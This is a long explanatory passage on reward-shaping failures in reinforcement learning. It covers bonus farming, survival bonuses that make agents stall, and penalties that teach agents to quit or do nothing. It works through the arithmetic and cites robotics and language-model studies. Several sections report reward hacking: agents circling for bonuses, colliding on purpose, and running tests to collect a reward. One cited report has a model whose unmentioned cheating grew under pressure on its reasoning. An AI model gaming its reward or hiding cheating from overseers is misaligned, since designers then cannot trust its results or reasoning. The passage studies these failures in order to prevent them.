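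Suppose a competent agent can finish the task in 25 actions, 16 of them forward steps. The goal is worth about 0.79 after discounting, and the bonuses add about 0.28, for a total of 1.07. Circling earns slightly more, and larger circles earn more still because they need fewer turns. If the designer had halved the bonus, the small circle would have earned 0.6 and finishing would have earned about 0.93.

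Without any shaping reward, agents completed the task in only 2.3% of episodes on average, so the low success rate with the bonus does not show that it made a working agent fail. PPO could learn the task with suitable help, since agents reached 100% with a reward function written by a person. The forward-step bonus instead gave the agent a different behavior to learn. It is also close to a constant bonus for staying in the episode, which can cause problems even if the agent never circles.

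### Does a larger reward for the goal help?

If an agent gets more reward from farming a bonus than from finishing the task, raising the reward for finishing can fix this. How large the increase must be depends on how far ahead the agent looks.

In the earlier DoorKey example, with a repeatable bonus of 0.2 for picking up the key, the agent should finish only if the goal reward is larger than the amount in this table.

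| Discount factor γ | Goal 20 steps after the key | Goal 100 steps after the key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 7.0 | about 32,000 |
| 0.95 | 5.2 | 313 |
| 0.99 | 12.0 | 26.9 |
| 0.999 | 102 | 110 |
| 0.9999 | 1,002 | 1,010 |

For discount factors close to 1, the required goal reward is roughly the bonus per step divided by 1 − γ. The key loop yields an average bonus of 0.1 per step, so raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the loop's discounted return about tenfold. The agent receives the goal reward only once, so that reward must rise by a similar factor, ignoring discounting before the agent reaches the goal. At low discount factors, the loop has little value, but discounting also reduces the value of a distant goal to almost nothing.

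In an episode with a time limit and no discounting, no goal reward is large enough to stop the farming. Suppose the agent has 200 steps and can tell how many are left. It can pick up the key 90 times and still reach the goal on step 199, earning 18 in bonuses plus the goal reward. Going straight to the goal earns one bonus of 0.2 plus the goal reward. The totals are 19 and 1.2 if the goal is worth 1, and 1,018 and 1,000.2 if it is worth 1,000, so farming first earns 17.8 more in either case. A larger goal reward only makes it more important to arrive before time runs out. The agent would have a perfect success rate, and a designer would notice the farming only from the length of its episodes.

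A dominant goal reward works much better if the bonuses have a fixed upper limit. Andre and Teller, for example, developed their published soccer team with genetic programming, which creates new programs by altering and recombining those that perform best. They scored each program on several parts, scaled so that each part outweighed all the less important ones combined. Kicking the ball could improve a program's score by at most a hundredth of a point in a whole game. Each goal improved it by one point, up to ten points, and winning was worth even more.

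A longer version of the paper adds that a kick counted in the player's favour only if the ball then rolled out of kicking range, so vibrating against the ball would have earned nothing. A player could still kick the ball, chase it and kick it again, but all its kicks together could earn no more than that hundredth of a point, however long the game lasted. Andre and Teller's team won one game, drew one and lost one at the competition, and finished in the middle of the rankings.

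A large enough ratio can also work without such a limit. *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used a weight of 1,000 for scoring and 0.05 for speed towards the ball. Even with γ = 0.999, moving towards the ball at one unit of speed for ever would earn only 50. The small term still affected training. Without it, agents practising against an untrained opponent learned more slowly at first but ended slightly better, while agents in the full one-against-one game ended slightly worse.

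None of this helps an agent that rarely reaches the goal during training. In *Situational Awareness by Risk-Conscious Skills* (2016), a simulated striker on a losing team received small rewards for moving to the ball and for dribbling far from the goal. It learned to dribble for a while and then stand on the ball. It averaged 1.7 goals, compared with about 74 for a second agent that had to reach a minimum level of reward and could not do so with the small rewards alone.

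The striker's habit of standing on the ball was a failure to learn rather than an exploit, because scoring already earned far more. The striker's average reward was −0.3, and the second agent's was 6.3. A higher reward for goals would have widened that gap, but the striker would still have had very few goals to learn from.

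## Why do per-step rewards make agents stall or quit?

Many designers deliberately reward an agent just for staying in the episode, and the forward-step bonus in DoorKey came close to doing the same. A survival bonus is a fixed amount that the agent receives at every step until the episode ends, and a step cost is a fixed amount that it loses at every step. The amount per step is the same whatever the agent does, but the agent can often change the total by influencing how long the episode lasts.

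### Adding a constant to every step

Suppose a designer adds a constant k to the reward at every step. In an episode of T steps, the return changes by

k + γk + … + γᵀ⁻¹k = k(1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ)

or by kT without discounting. If the task never ends, every policy gains the same k / (1 − γ), so their ranking stays as it was. (The constant is then potential-based, with a potential of −k / (1 − γ) in every state.) The ranking also stays the same if all episodes have the same fixed length.

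If the agent can influence the episode length T, adding a constant k to each step's reward can change the best policy. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* treats the end of an episode as a state that the agent never leaves and where the reward is 0 at every step. Ending the episode therefore gives up all later bonuses if k is positive and avoids all later penalties if k is negative. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes this problem for rewards inferred from preferences between segments of behaviour. These preferences don't determine the constant, so an arbitrary choice of k can determine whether the agent does better by ending the episode or prolonging it.

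The table works through both signs for a goal worth 1, a limit of 200 steps and no discounting.

| Reward per step | Behaviour | Base reward | Sum of per-step rewards | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +0.02 | Reach the goal at step 10 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| +0.02 | Reach the goal at step 200 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| +0.02 | Never reach the goal | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| −0.05 | Reach a goal 30 steps away | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
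| −0.05 | Fail on the first step | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| −0.05 | Wander until the limit | 0 | −10 | −10 |

With the survival bonus, the agent gets the most reward by waiting until the last step to finish. Even if it never finishes, it gets over three times as much reward as it would by finishing promptly. The step penalty makes ending the episode at once the best strategy, for example by stepping into lava.

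Discounting makes waiting less attractive. With a goal reward of 1 and a per-step bonus of k, an agent next to the goal gets a return of 1 + k if it enters now, or k + γ(1 + k) if it waits one step first. Waiting is better if k is greater than (1 − γ)/γ, which is about 0.010 for γ = 0.99 and 0.053 for γ = 0.95. A bonus of 0.02 therefore makes the agent stall at γ = 0.99 but not at γ = 0.95. The threshold for k is the same at any distance from the goal.

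Whether an agent does better by quitting depends heavily on its distance from the goal. With a goal reward of 1 and no discounting, failing on the first step beats walking n steps to the goal if the penalty per step is greater than 1/(n − 1). This threshold is about 0.034 for a goal 30 steps away and 0.010 for one 100 steps away. A smaller penalty can still lead an agent to learn to quit before it finds a short route. If the penalty is 0.01 per step, walking 30 steps to the goal earns 0.7, but an untrained agent that wanders for 150 steps before finding it earns −0.5 and would do better to fail immediately.

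### What can an agent learn from a constant alone?

Kostrikov and colleagues came close to testing a pure survival bonus while studying adversarial imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy an expert. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert, and the agent's reward rises with D. One common reward formula, −log(1 − D), is always positive, and another, log D, is always negative.

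*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal et al., 2018) replaced the discriminator with one that always output 0.5, so the agent received a reward of about 0.69 at every step and no information about the expert. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, the agent still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score. The environment's score includes a survival bonus, so much of that 1,000 may have come from staying upright.

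The always-positive formula failed completely when a robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, even with 600 human demonstrations. An agent with this reward can earn more by looping or making small movements near the expert's path than by finishing. With formulas that can go negative, agents often learned to end the episode early, because the discriminator easily recognizes their clumsy steps early in training and most rewards are therefore negative. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the first tendency survival bias and the second termination bias.

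*DERAIL* (2020) includes two small tasks that test whether an algorithm favours long or short episodes regardless of the reward. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so an algorithm with either bias will do well on one task and badly on the other.

Kostrikov and colleagues corrected the bias by also learning a reward for the state that follows the end of an episode. If that reward is r, ending the episode adds γr / (1 − γ) to the return instead of 0. Adding this sum directly made training much less stable, so they had the agent learn the state's value gradually, as it does for other states.

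### An object localiser that stopped stopping

Singh and Singh (2026), in *Motion-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Object Localization*, trained an agent to improve the boxes an object detector draws around things in photographs. At each of up to 15 steps, the agent could move or resize the box and decide whether to stop. They measured each box by its overlap with the correct one, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match).

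In one version of the reward, the agent received the current overlap at every step, initially about 0.42. For stopping, it received ten times the final overlap. It was also penalized when the box strayed from the path predicted by the box's last movement. By the 26th round of training, the average probability of stopping had fallen below 1%, and it never recovered.

Singh and Singh point out that 15 rewards of 0.42 add up to 6.3, while stopping with a typical final overlap gave at most 6.0. This margin is small, though they call it large, and with their discount factor of 0.99 the 15 rewards are worth only 5.9. Comparing the two choices for the same box is more informative. If the overlap stays at u, stopping on the first step gives u + 10u = 11u, and continuing for all 15 steps gives about 14u after discounting. Continuing therefore gives about a quarter more reward, however good the box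 is.

An agent could have earned even more by stopping on the last step, collecting both the accumulated overlap and the bonus. But Singh and Singh did not give the agent a step counter, so it could not identify the last step.

The accumulated reward does not explain the whole failure, because average overlap fell from 0.42 to 0.21 during training even though the agent received reward for overlap at every step. The movement penalty probably contributed. It was calculated as if the box would keep moving at the same speed, so it penalized the agent for slowing down near the object.

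The repaired reward used the change in overlap, subtracted 0.05 per step, and penalized abrupt changes of action instead of departures from the predicted course. The probability of stopping then rose from 0.50 to 0.69 over 70 rounds. Singh and Singh attribute the increase to the new penalty. However, gains and losses in overlap cancel, much as potential-based rewards do, so the agent no longer gained reward by lingering. Using the change in overlap might have been enough by itself, and the experiment does not separate its effect from that of the new penalty.

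By contrast, the repaired agent took only 1.0 to 1.2 steps per image, so it rarely corrected a box more than once. Under the new reward, an extra step is worth taking only if it raises the overlap by at least about 0.008, but the trained agents lowered the overlap on average. None of the agents beat the original detector on the main accuracy measure. Singh and Singh attribute this to the agent's visual features, which they say contained no information that the detector lacked.

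### A navigator that collided on purpose

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Imagined Potential Games*, trained an agent to move through narrow hallways and intersections among other agents controlled by a planning program. Some hallways had room for only one agent, so the learner sometimes had to back out and let another pass. At every step, its reward was the reduction in its squared distance from the goal, minus a penalty for accelerating and turning. Reaching the goal earned a large reward, and a collision ended the episode.

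When the goal term was positive but smaller than the effort term, the agent stayed where it was. For example, if the goal term adds 0.3 for a step forward and the effort term subtracts 0.5, the agent loses 0.2 by taking the step and nothing by standing still. The large reward at the goal may still have outweighed these losses, but the agent had to reach the goal to learn that.

Agents also collided deliberately. When an agent backed away to let another pass, the goal term became negative, and a collision stopped the losses. Ignoring discounting, an agent that later reaches the goal regains all the reward it lost from the goal term while backing up. Colliding was therefore most attractive to agents that had not yet learned to reach the goal, which suggests that it could keep them from ever learning to do so. Raising the collision penalty made agents stay so far from walls that they would not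 enter a narrow hallway.

Sun and colleagues considered rewarding the agent for moving at a desired speed, but standing still is often the right thing to do in a hallway. They instead guaranteed the agent a reward of at least 0.01 for every step it was alive, so it could no longer avoid negative rewards by ending the episode.

With this floor, an agent earns 0.01 for backing away and can earn much more for approaching, so it can collect reward by moving back and forth, as it could with the clipped distance bonus. The effort term also has no effect at steps where the floor applies. Sun and colleagues do not report circling, and the reward for reaching the goal may have been large enough to prevent it. They do report that agents that had learned to yield took a long time to learn to reach the goal, and that one agent became more aggressive as training continued, relying on the others to give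 way. They published no comparison with and without the floor, so its role in these problems is unknown.

### Why do walking robots still get survival bonuses?

*HuMBLE* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used a constant survival reward to train walking controllers for humanoid robots from Boston Dynamics and Unitree. Standard benchmarks also use survival rewards. The simulated Humanoid receives 5 per step by default for staying healthy, according to *LPPG-RL* (2025), and the four-legged Ant receives 1, according to *SafeExplorer* (2026).

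The survival bonus prevents quitting. Training episodes usually end when the robot falls, because otherwise early training data would consist mostly of a character struggling on the ground (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018, *DeepMimic*). But a walking robot also receives many penalties, such as those for high torque and sliding feet. If these outweigh its other rewards, falling immediately is the best way to avoid them. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) demonstrated this with a simulated pendulum. With costs alone, ending episodes early created a local optimum in which the pendulum left the permitted region to avoid further costs. A survival bonus or a penalty for ending the episode can correct this. Zhang and colleagues use their bonus to discourage early endings and keep the total reward positive.

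The size of the per-step bonus can affect whether an agent stalls. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, trained a two-legged walker ten times with each of three bonuses and tested it without any bonus. With a bonus of 0 it fell forward, with the default of 1 it learned to walk, and with 5 it balanced but never took a step.

A simple calculation suggests why a large bonus discourages walking. Suppose standing still is safe and earns k per step, while walking earns w more per step but ends in a fall with probability p at each step. Walking has the higher return if

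p < w(1 − γ) / (γk)

With w = 1, γ = 0.99 and a bonus of 1, walking is worthwhile only if the agent falls less than about once in 99 steps. With a bonus of 5, it must fall less than about once in 495 steps. A beginner falls much more often, so it does better to stand still. A skilled walker would earn more than an agent that stands still, but the beginner can get stuck because standing still gives it little practice at walking.

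*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) reports this problem on Humanoid. Its algorithm makes random changes to a policy and moves it towards those that score better. It found policies that stood still for 1,000 steps and earned a reward of almost 5,000. Earlier researchers had used scores of 2,500 and 5,280 as signs of success, and a Humanoid can pass the lower one without walking. Mania and colleagues subtracted the per-step bonus during training but still evaluated with the usual score. *ClipUp* (2020) and *Multitask Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning with Long and Short Episodes* (2022) report the same behavior and the same solution.

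Removing the bonus helped in these experiments but prevented walking in Reda and colleagues' experiment. The learning algorithm may explain the difference. The three methods that worked without a bonus judge a policy by its score over whole episodes, whereas Reda and colleagues used TD3, which learns to estimate future reward from individual steps. Mania and colleagues suspected that designers added the bonuses for policies that choose actions partly at random, since such policies keep moving anyway.

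A robot can also stall when it has other rewards for moving. The robot in *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) received a reward at every step for following a commanded speed, yet it tended to stop in front of stepping stones and balance beams to avoid falling. Its designers added a bonus for keeping its forward speed close to the commanded speed.

Designers can also keep rewards from going negative without adding a bonus. *SafeExplorer* describes an environment for the four-legged Go1 robot that replaces any negative total for a step with zero. This removes the incentive to fall, but the agent can no longer distinguish a slightly bad step from a terrible one. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026) instead rewrites penalties for power use, jerky movement and instability as bounded rewards that are never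 negative. Its training method scales down the reward when the robot violates a safety limit. Scaling by 0.2 lowers a reward of 1 to 0.2, as intended, but it would shrink a penalty of −1 to −0.2, so the robot would be penalized less for violating the limit.

### When is a survival bonus harmless?

A survival bonus does little harm in walking tasks because they have no goal that ends the episode. Only failure ends it early, so all policies that never fail receive the same total bonus. The time limit doesn't change this, provided the learning algorithm doesn't treat running out of time as a failure. An algorithm that assigns zero value to the future when time runs out underestimates the value of walking steadily. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), correcting this raised the total reward by about 10% to 20%.

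If the task has a finish, the designer can keep the bonus below the waiting threshold or continue to pay it after a success. With a bonus of 0.02 and a limit of 200 steps, an agent that finishes at step 10 would receive the remaining 190 bonuses at once, worth 3.8, for a total of 5. It would earn the same total by waiting until step 200 to finish, so with any discounting, finishing early is better. An agent that fails must lose the remaining bonuses, because a constant that continues after every ending has no effect on the best policy and gives the agent no reason to avoid failure.

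## Why do penalties for effort, collisions and errors teach agents to do nothing?

Unlike a per-step penalty, penalties for collisions, effort or errors depend on the agent's actions, so an agent that does nothing usually avoids them all. Attempting the task therefore has to earn more reward than doing nothing, which is hard early in training because most attempts fail.

### When is trying better than doing nothing?

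Suppose an agent can stand still and earn 0, or it can attempt a task. The attempt succeeds with probability p and earns a goal reward G. Otherwise it ends in a collision, which costs C. The effort costs E either way. The expected reward for an attempt is

pG − (1 − p)C − E

The expected reward for an attempt is positive if p is greater than (C + E) / (G + C). With G = 10, C = 20 and E = 1, trying is better than doing nothing only if the agent succeeds more than 70% of the time. The table shows the expected reward for an attempt at three levels of skill, always with G = 10.

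| Collision penalty C | Effort cost E | p = 0.05 | p = 0.95 | p = 1 | Trying pays if p exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | −2.4 | 8.4 | 9 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 1 | −19.5 | 7.5 | 9 | 0.70 |
| 200 | 1 | −190.5 | −1.5 | 9 | 0.957 |
| 20 | 12 | −30.5 | −3.5 | −2 | never |

With C = 20 and E = 1, an attempt has an expected reward of −19.5 for a beginner that succeeds 5% of the time and 7.5 for a skilled agent that succeeds 95% of the time. Doing the task is still the best policy, but a beginner gets more reward by standing still, so this is a learning trap. With E = 12, even an agent that never fails loses 2 per attempt, so standing still is the best policy at every level of skill. This is a do-nothing optimum.

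The reward function alone does not always determine whether standing still is optimal or a trap that keeps the agent from a better policy. With C = 200, an agent has to succeed in about 96% of attempts to break even. Standing still is a trap if the agent can learn to succeed more often than that, but it is optimal if the agent's sensors are too poor for any policy to reach that rate.

An agent that has learned to do nothing is unlikely to change, because it gets no practice. Suppose each attempt raises p by 0.001, starting from 0.05. With C = 20 and E = 1, the expected reward per attempt stays negative for the first 650 attempts, and the agent loses about 6,300 in total over that period. If p levels off at 0.95, the agent needs about 970 more attempts to recover the loss, and it comes out ahead only after that. A standard learning algorithm estimates the reward for an attempt at the agent's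 present skill, without counting the skill the agent would gain. Training therefore makes attempts rarer, which slows any improvement.

### Why the trap and the optimum need different cures

An agent in a learning trap needs help to get past the threshold. The designer can start the agent with demonstrations or easier versions of the task, or introduce the collision penalty gradually. In the example, removing the collision penalty lowers the threshold to 0.1, which is still too high for a beginner with p = 0.05, so the effort penalty would also have to start lower.

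None of this helps when doing nothing is the optimal policy. If demonstrations bring the agent to p = 0.95 and E is 12, it loses 3.5 per attempt on average, and further training will teach it to stop trying. The designer has to change the reward, for example by raising G above 12 or lowering E below 10. Even then, the agent may have to get through a learning trap.

Permanently weakening the penalty can also be the wrong way to fix a trap, because the size of C determines how much risk the trained agent will accept. With C = 2, it should attempt a task that it expects to fail 70% of the time. If a collision does twice as much harm as the task does good, the designer should keep C = 20 and help the agent learn.

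### Four collision penalties for a robot arm

In *OptLayer*, Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017) varied the size of a collision penalty while training a simulated two-joint arm to move its tip to a target without hitting an obstacle. An episode lasted up to 200 steps, and a collision ended it. At each step, the arm lost reward equal to the distance between its tip and the target, and it gained 2 if that distance was at most 3 cm.

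| Penalty for a collision | Result after 15,000 training episodes |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | The arm never learned to avoid the obstacle |
| 100 | The arm earned about as much as with a penalty of 200 |
| 200 | The arm collided half as often as with a penalty of 100 |
| 1,000 | The arm collided less but stayed near its starting position and ignored targets further away |

The act-or-idle comparison roughly fits these results. An arm that reaches the target after 50 steps and stays there collects a total reward of about 300. If every failed attempt ends in a collision, and we ignore discounting and the small distance penalties, trying has a higher expected return than idling when the success rate is above 6% for the lowest collision penalty, 25% and 40% for the middle two, and 77% for the highest. An arm that is still learning can reach a 25% success rate much sooner than a 77% one.

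Under the highest penalty, the arm stayed near the start, which Pham and colleagues call the optimal strategy. More likely, the arm failed to learn a better one, because an arm that reliably avoided the obstacle could still have earned about 300 whenever the target was within reach.

The lowest penalty may instead have failed because some targets were out of reach. If the tip can get no closer than 15 cm and the distance is in metres, the arm loses up to 30 in reward by waiting out the episode, but only 20 by colliding early. Pham and colleagues report that the arm sometimes hit the obstacle and so started a new episode, which the lowest penalty was too small to prevent. A penalty of 1,000 was large enough to stop the arm from trying to reach the target.

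OptLayer prevents collisions with a calculation between the neural network and the robot arm that replaces each unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Training still penalizes the network for proposing unsafe actions, but the arm can practise without hitting anything. This works only if the designer can write the safety limits as explicit constraints.

### A crowd that stands still

In *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds*, Kwiatkowski, Kalogeiton and colleagues (2022) trained simulated pedestrians to walk past one another to their goals. At every step, an agent lost a fixed amount for each collision it was in. For 12 agents crossing a circle, a penalty of about 0.05 gave the best results, and agents reached their goals less reliably with much larger or smaller penalties. When 50 agents had to cross at an intersection of two corridors and the penalty was 20, most did not move.

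With the weights that Kwiatkowski and colleagues list, an agent that stands still loses about 1 per step for not walking at a comfortable speed. If those weights also applied at the intersection, the small collision penalty was a twentieth of that loss for each step in contact with someone, and the large one was 20 times that loss. Under the large penalty, walking was worthwhile only if the agent touched someone less than about once in 18 steps. An agent that had just started training would struggle to achieve that in a dense crowd.

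The crowd with the largest penalty used the least energy, so ranking the crowds by energy use alone would have put the worst one first. Under other design choices, one group often crossed efficiently while the other stayed where it was, so the success rate levelled off at 50%.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues also considered a reward that only penalizes energy use. They estimate that a person walking at v metres per second uses 2.23 + 1.26v² joules per second for each kilogram of body weight, so walking at 1.33 metres per second uses the least energy per metre. Unlike in the act-or-idle comparison, the agent is penalized even when it stands still. The table applies their formula to an agent 8 metres from its goal, with 200 steps of a twelfth of a second each.

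| Behaviour | Energy, no discounting (J/kg) | Energy, γ = 0.99 (J/kg) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walk to the goal at 1.33 m/s | 27.1 | 19.3 |
| Walk to the goal at 0.8 m/s | 30.4 | 17.7 |
| Stand still until time runs out | 37.2 | 16.1 |
| Walk at 1.33 m/s and never find the goal | 74.3 | 32.2 |

Without discounting, walking to the goal is the best policy, but standing still is far better than walking around without finding it. The agent may therefore learn to stand still before it learns to reach the goal, and starting it close to the goal could help. With γ = 0.99, standing still is the best policy, because much of its penalty comes late and discounting shrinks it. Training near the goal would not change that for an agent 8 metres away. The fix is to change the discounting or the time limit, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest both.

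### Charging a vessel for waiting

A designer can also penalize idling. If standing still incurs a penalty of K, trying is better than idling when p is greater than (C + E − K) / (G + C). In the first example, a penalty of 6 for idling lowers the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5. With E = 12, the same penalty changes doing nothing from the optimum to a learning trap, because an agent that never fails now loses less by acting than by idling.

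In *Taming an autonomous surface vehicle for path following and collision avoidance*, Meyer, Robinson and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated vessel to follow a path around obstacles. They added a penalty for every step because they were concerned that the vessel would stop at a safe spot. Their reward weights path following by w and obstacle avoidance by 1 − w. They set the penalty at 1.2w so that a vessel moving along the path at a tenth of its top speed receives zero net reward.

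| Behaviour, with no obstacle nearby | Reward per step without the living cost | Reward per step with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standing still far from the path | 0 | −1.2w |
| Standing still on the path | w | −0.2w |
| Following the path at a tenth of top speed | 1.2w | 0 |
| Following the path at top speed | 3w | 1.8w |

Without the living cost, the vessel would have earned reward for stopping on the path. With the living cost, the vessel learned to move and reached its goal in 84% to 100% of test episodes, depending on w. Meyer and colleagues did not report training a vessel without the living cost, so we don't know whether it would have stopped.

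A penalty on every time step can make failure attractive, as it did in the previous section. Here, a collision ends the episode with a penalty of 2,000(1 − w). With the vessel's discount factor of 0.999, standing still far from the path forever adds up to a penalty of 1,200w. If w is above 0.625, colliding immediately brings a smaller penalty than waiting there. A vessel that can follow the path has a better option than either. Some driving rewards similarly give a higher return for crashing than for staying parked.

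### Language-model agents that stop acting

Designers of language-model agents want them to follow rules as well as finish tasks. For example, an agent that makes phone calls for someone should not call outside business hours or skip a required identity check. Breaking such rules often makes the agent more likely to appear to succeed, so rewarding only the outcome does not discourage it. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) studied how to penalize violations without making the agent passive.

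Their training, like that in the boat-race experiment with language models, compares each attempt's score with its group's average. If all attempts fail, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from them. A penalty for violations lets the model learn from failed attempts by giving them different scores. But those scores then differ only by the number of violations, so no failed attempt can score higher than one that takes no actions and therefore has no violations.

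Li and Shi tested an error penalty in theorem proving. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In one condition, the model lost reward for each step that Lean rejected and gained nothing for finishing a proof. Its success rate fell to essentially zero on all three random seeds.

In the act-or-idle comparison, this condition has G = 0. A flawless proof earns 0, the same as no proof, and any chance of an error makes trying worse than not trying. Doing nothing was therefore optimal, so a better learning algorithm would not have helped. Adding a credit for good steps to the same penalty led to perfect success on one seed and collapse on the other two. Three reward schemes without a penalty kept working on every seed.

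The full recipe keeps the reward for the outcome and adds a program that checks each action against fixed rules. An action that breaks a rule gets a penalty, and an action that meets an outstanding requirement gets a credit. Li and Shi scale the outcome rewards and the rule-based rewards separately before combining them, so that neither drowns out the other. They also start training with a few scripted demonstrations of compliant behaviour and fade out the rule-based rewards once the agent follows the rules reliably. They give four design rules:

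- **Penalize specific actions that a program can check.** An agent can avoid a penalty for unproductive steps by taking no steps.
- **Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act.** The penalty should only influence how the agent does the task.
- **Pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant action.** Without the credit, the agent learned compliant behaviour more slowly and less stably.
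- **Make the compliant action easy to find and hard to fake.** A credit has no effect if the agent never tries the action, and an agent can exploit a vague target.

Li and Shi trained models on simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks. Models trained only on the outcome solved the tasks but broke rules in nearly every episode. Models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters trained on the full recipe, which included the penalty, the credit and the demonstrations, broke no rules in almost all episodes and still had high success rates. Models trained with the penalty but neither the credit nor the demonstrations did not reliably solve the tasks while following the rules.

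They also used TerminalBench, a benchmark in which agents run real shell commands and can damage files in the test environment. The table shows averages over five seeds for a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Measure | Outcome reward only | With penalty for harmful actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |
| Task success | 12.2% | 9.7% |

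The agents clearly did not avoid violations by becoming passive. But the small difference in success is within the variation between seeds, and success was low in both cases. As Li and Shi acknowledge, the experiment therefore does not show how the penalty would affect an agent that usually succeeds.

Rewarding activity can also increase it without producing more progress. In a software-repair experiment, a model was rewarded for running tests and making edits, and penalized for careless actions. By the end of training, it ran tests about 8 to 13 times per episode but solved essentially nothing, like the model trained on the outcome alone. The reward for testing is an event bonus, so the model may have run some tests just to collect it. Li and Shi note that this reward explains part of the increase in testing, but careless actions also became rarer.

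The value of demonstrations was clearest in a task with a hidden requirement. To change a protected file, the agent first had to read an access file and request permission, or the change would silently fail. The agent never read the access file on its own, so it was never rewarded for reading it. Every method that used only rewards ended with a success rate of zero, but adding one demonstration led to a 100% success rate on new cases.

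On an airline customer-service benchmark, generic rules, such as confirming before a risky action, led the model to avoid risky actions altogether within a handful of training rounds. Rules based on the airline's own procedures prevented this, but on average they did not beat the outcome reward alone. They specified which changes to a booking were allowed, but not which one the customer wanted.

Li and Shi also let the model judge its own behaviour on this benchmark. Its judgements predicted failures better than the written rules did, with an F1 score of 0.63 against 0.23 (F1 combines missed failures and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). But when they used the judgements as the training reward, the model's task reward fell from 0.01 to zero, so a signal can be useful for finding failures and still be a bad reward.

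A penalty can also shift behaviour to where the penalty doesn't apply, instead of stopping it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a related case from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent, but signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of cheating that the model did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

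### Penalizing wrong answers until a model answers nothing

For a model that answers questions, doing nothing means declining to answer. Researchers increasingly recommend a scoring rule that gives 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so that models stop guessing. This is the act-or-idle comparison with G = 1, C = λ and no effort penalty. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining if the probability of being correct is above λ / (1 + λ), which is about 82% for λ = 4.5.

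Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show that training with this rule can instead teach a model to abstain on everything. Suppose λ is 4.5 and the model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on 30% of the questions and a 30% chance on the rest. The expected scores are:

- Answering everything earns −1.86 per question.
- Answering nothing earns 0.
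- Answering only the questions that the model knows well earns 0.135 per question.

The third policy is the best, and a model that learned to tell the two kinds of question apart would find it. But most questions push the model towards answering less, and they do so much more strongly than the questions it knows well push it towards answering more. If all questions share the parameters that control whether the model answers, it can stop answering before it learns the difference.

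Designers often expect a second term to prevent such drift. Language-model training usually includes an anchor, a penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour. Che and colleagues show why this anchor fails here. Suppose the model answers a question with probability σ, which it computes from a number v. A higher v means a higher σ. The training signal for v is

σ(1 − σ) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

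Here m is the expected score for answering, v₀ is the value of v before training, and β is the strength of the anchor. The first term in the brackets comes from the reward, and the second pulls v back towards v₀. Both are multiplied by σ(1 − σ), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 times. So as the model stops answering, both the effect of the reward and the pull back to its original behaviour weaken.

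In this analysis, the collapse requires three conditions:

- Answering everything loses reward on average.
- The questions share a limited internal signal that controls whether the model answers.
- Abstaining is an action that the model can choose during training.

If each question had its own v, for example, v would rise for the questions the model knows well, and the model would learn to answer them.

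The collapse is easy to miss in the training records because the average reward rises from −1.86 towards 0, quickly at first and then more slowly, as it might in a successful run. Tracking the share of questions the model answers would reveal the problem. In theory, the model can eventually start answering again, but this can take an extremely long time.

Reducing λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, may not help once answers have become rare. Many training methods divide each score by the spread of scores in its group of attempts. If one attempt out of eight gives a wrong answer and the other seven abstain, the wrong answer gets a score of −2.65 whether λ is 1 or 4.5. A single correct answer would get +2.65. The method therefore behaves as if λ were 1, encouraging answers that are more than 50% likely to be right and discouraging those that are less likely. With λ = 4.5, this encourages answers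 with a 50% to 82% chance of success, where the intended rule is to abstain.

This failure can also occur without a shaping reward. If a wrong answer really does 4.5 times as much harm as a correct answer does good, for example in medical advice, the penalty is part of the base reward, and removing it would change the task. Total silence is still a failure, because it earns 0 when 0.135 is possible, but here it is a learning trap in the base objective.

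Che and colleagues therefore keep the penalty out of training. Their model must answer every question and also report a confidence c between 0 and 1. It gets one reward for being correct and another for an accurate confidence report:

1 − (Y − c)²

Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true probability of being correct is q, the expected score is highest when the reported confidence c equals q, and its slope is 2(q − c). If a model reports zero confidence in an answer that has a 90% chance of being correct, the slope is 1.8, which pushes the model strongly towards a higher report. After training, the designer has the system withhold any answer whose reported confidence is below λ / (1 + λ). The designer can change λ without retraining the model.

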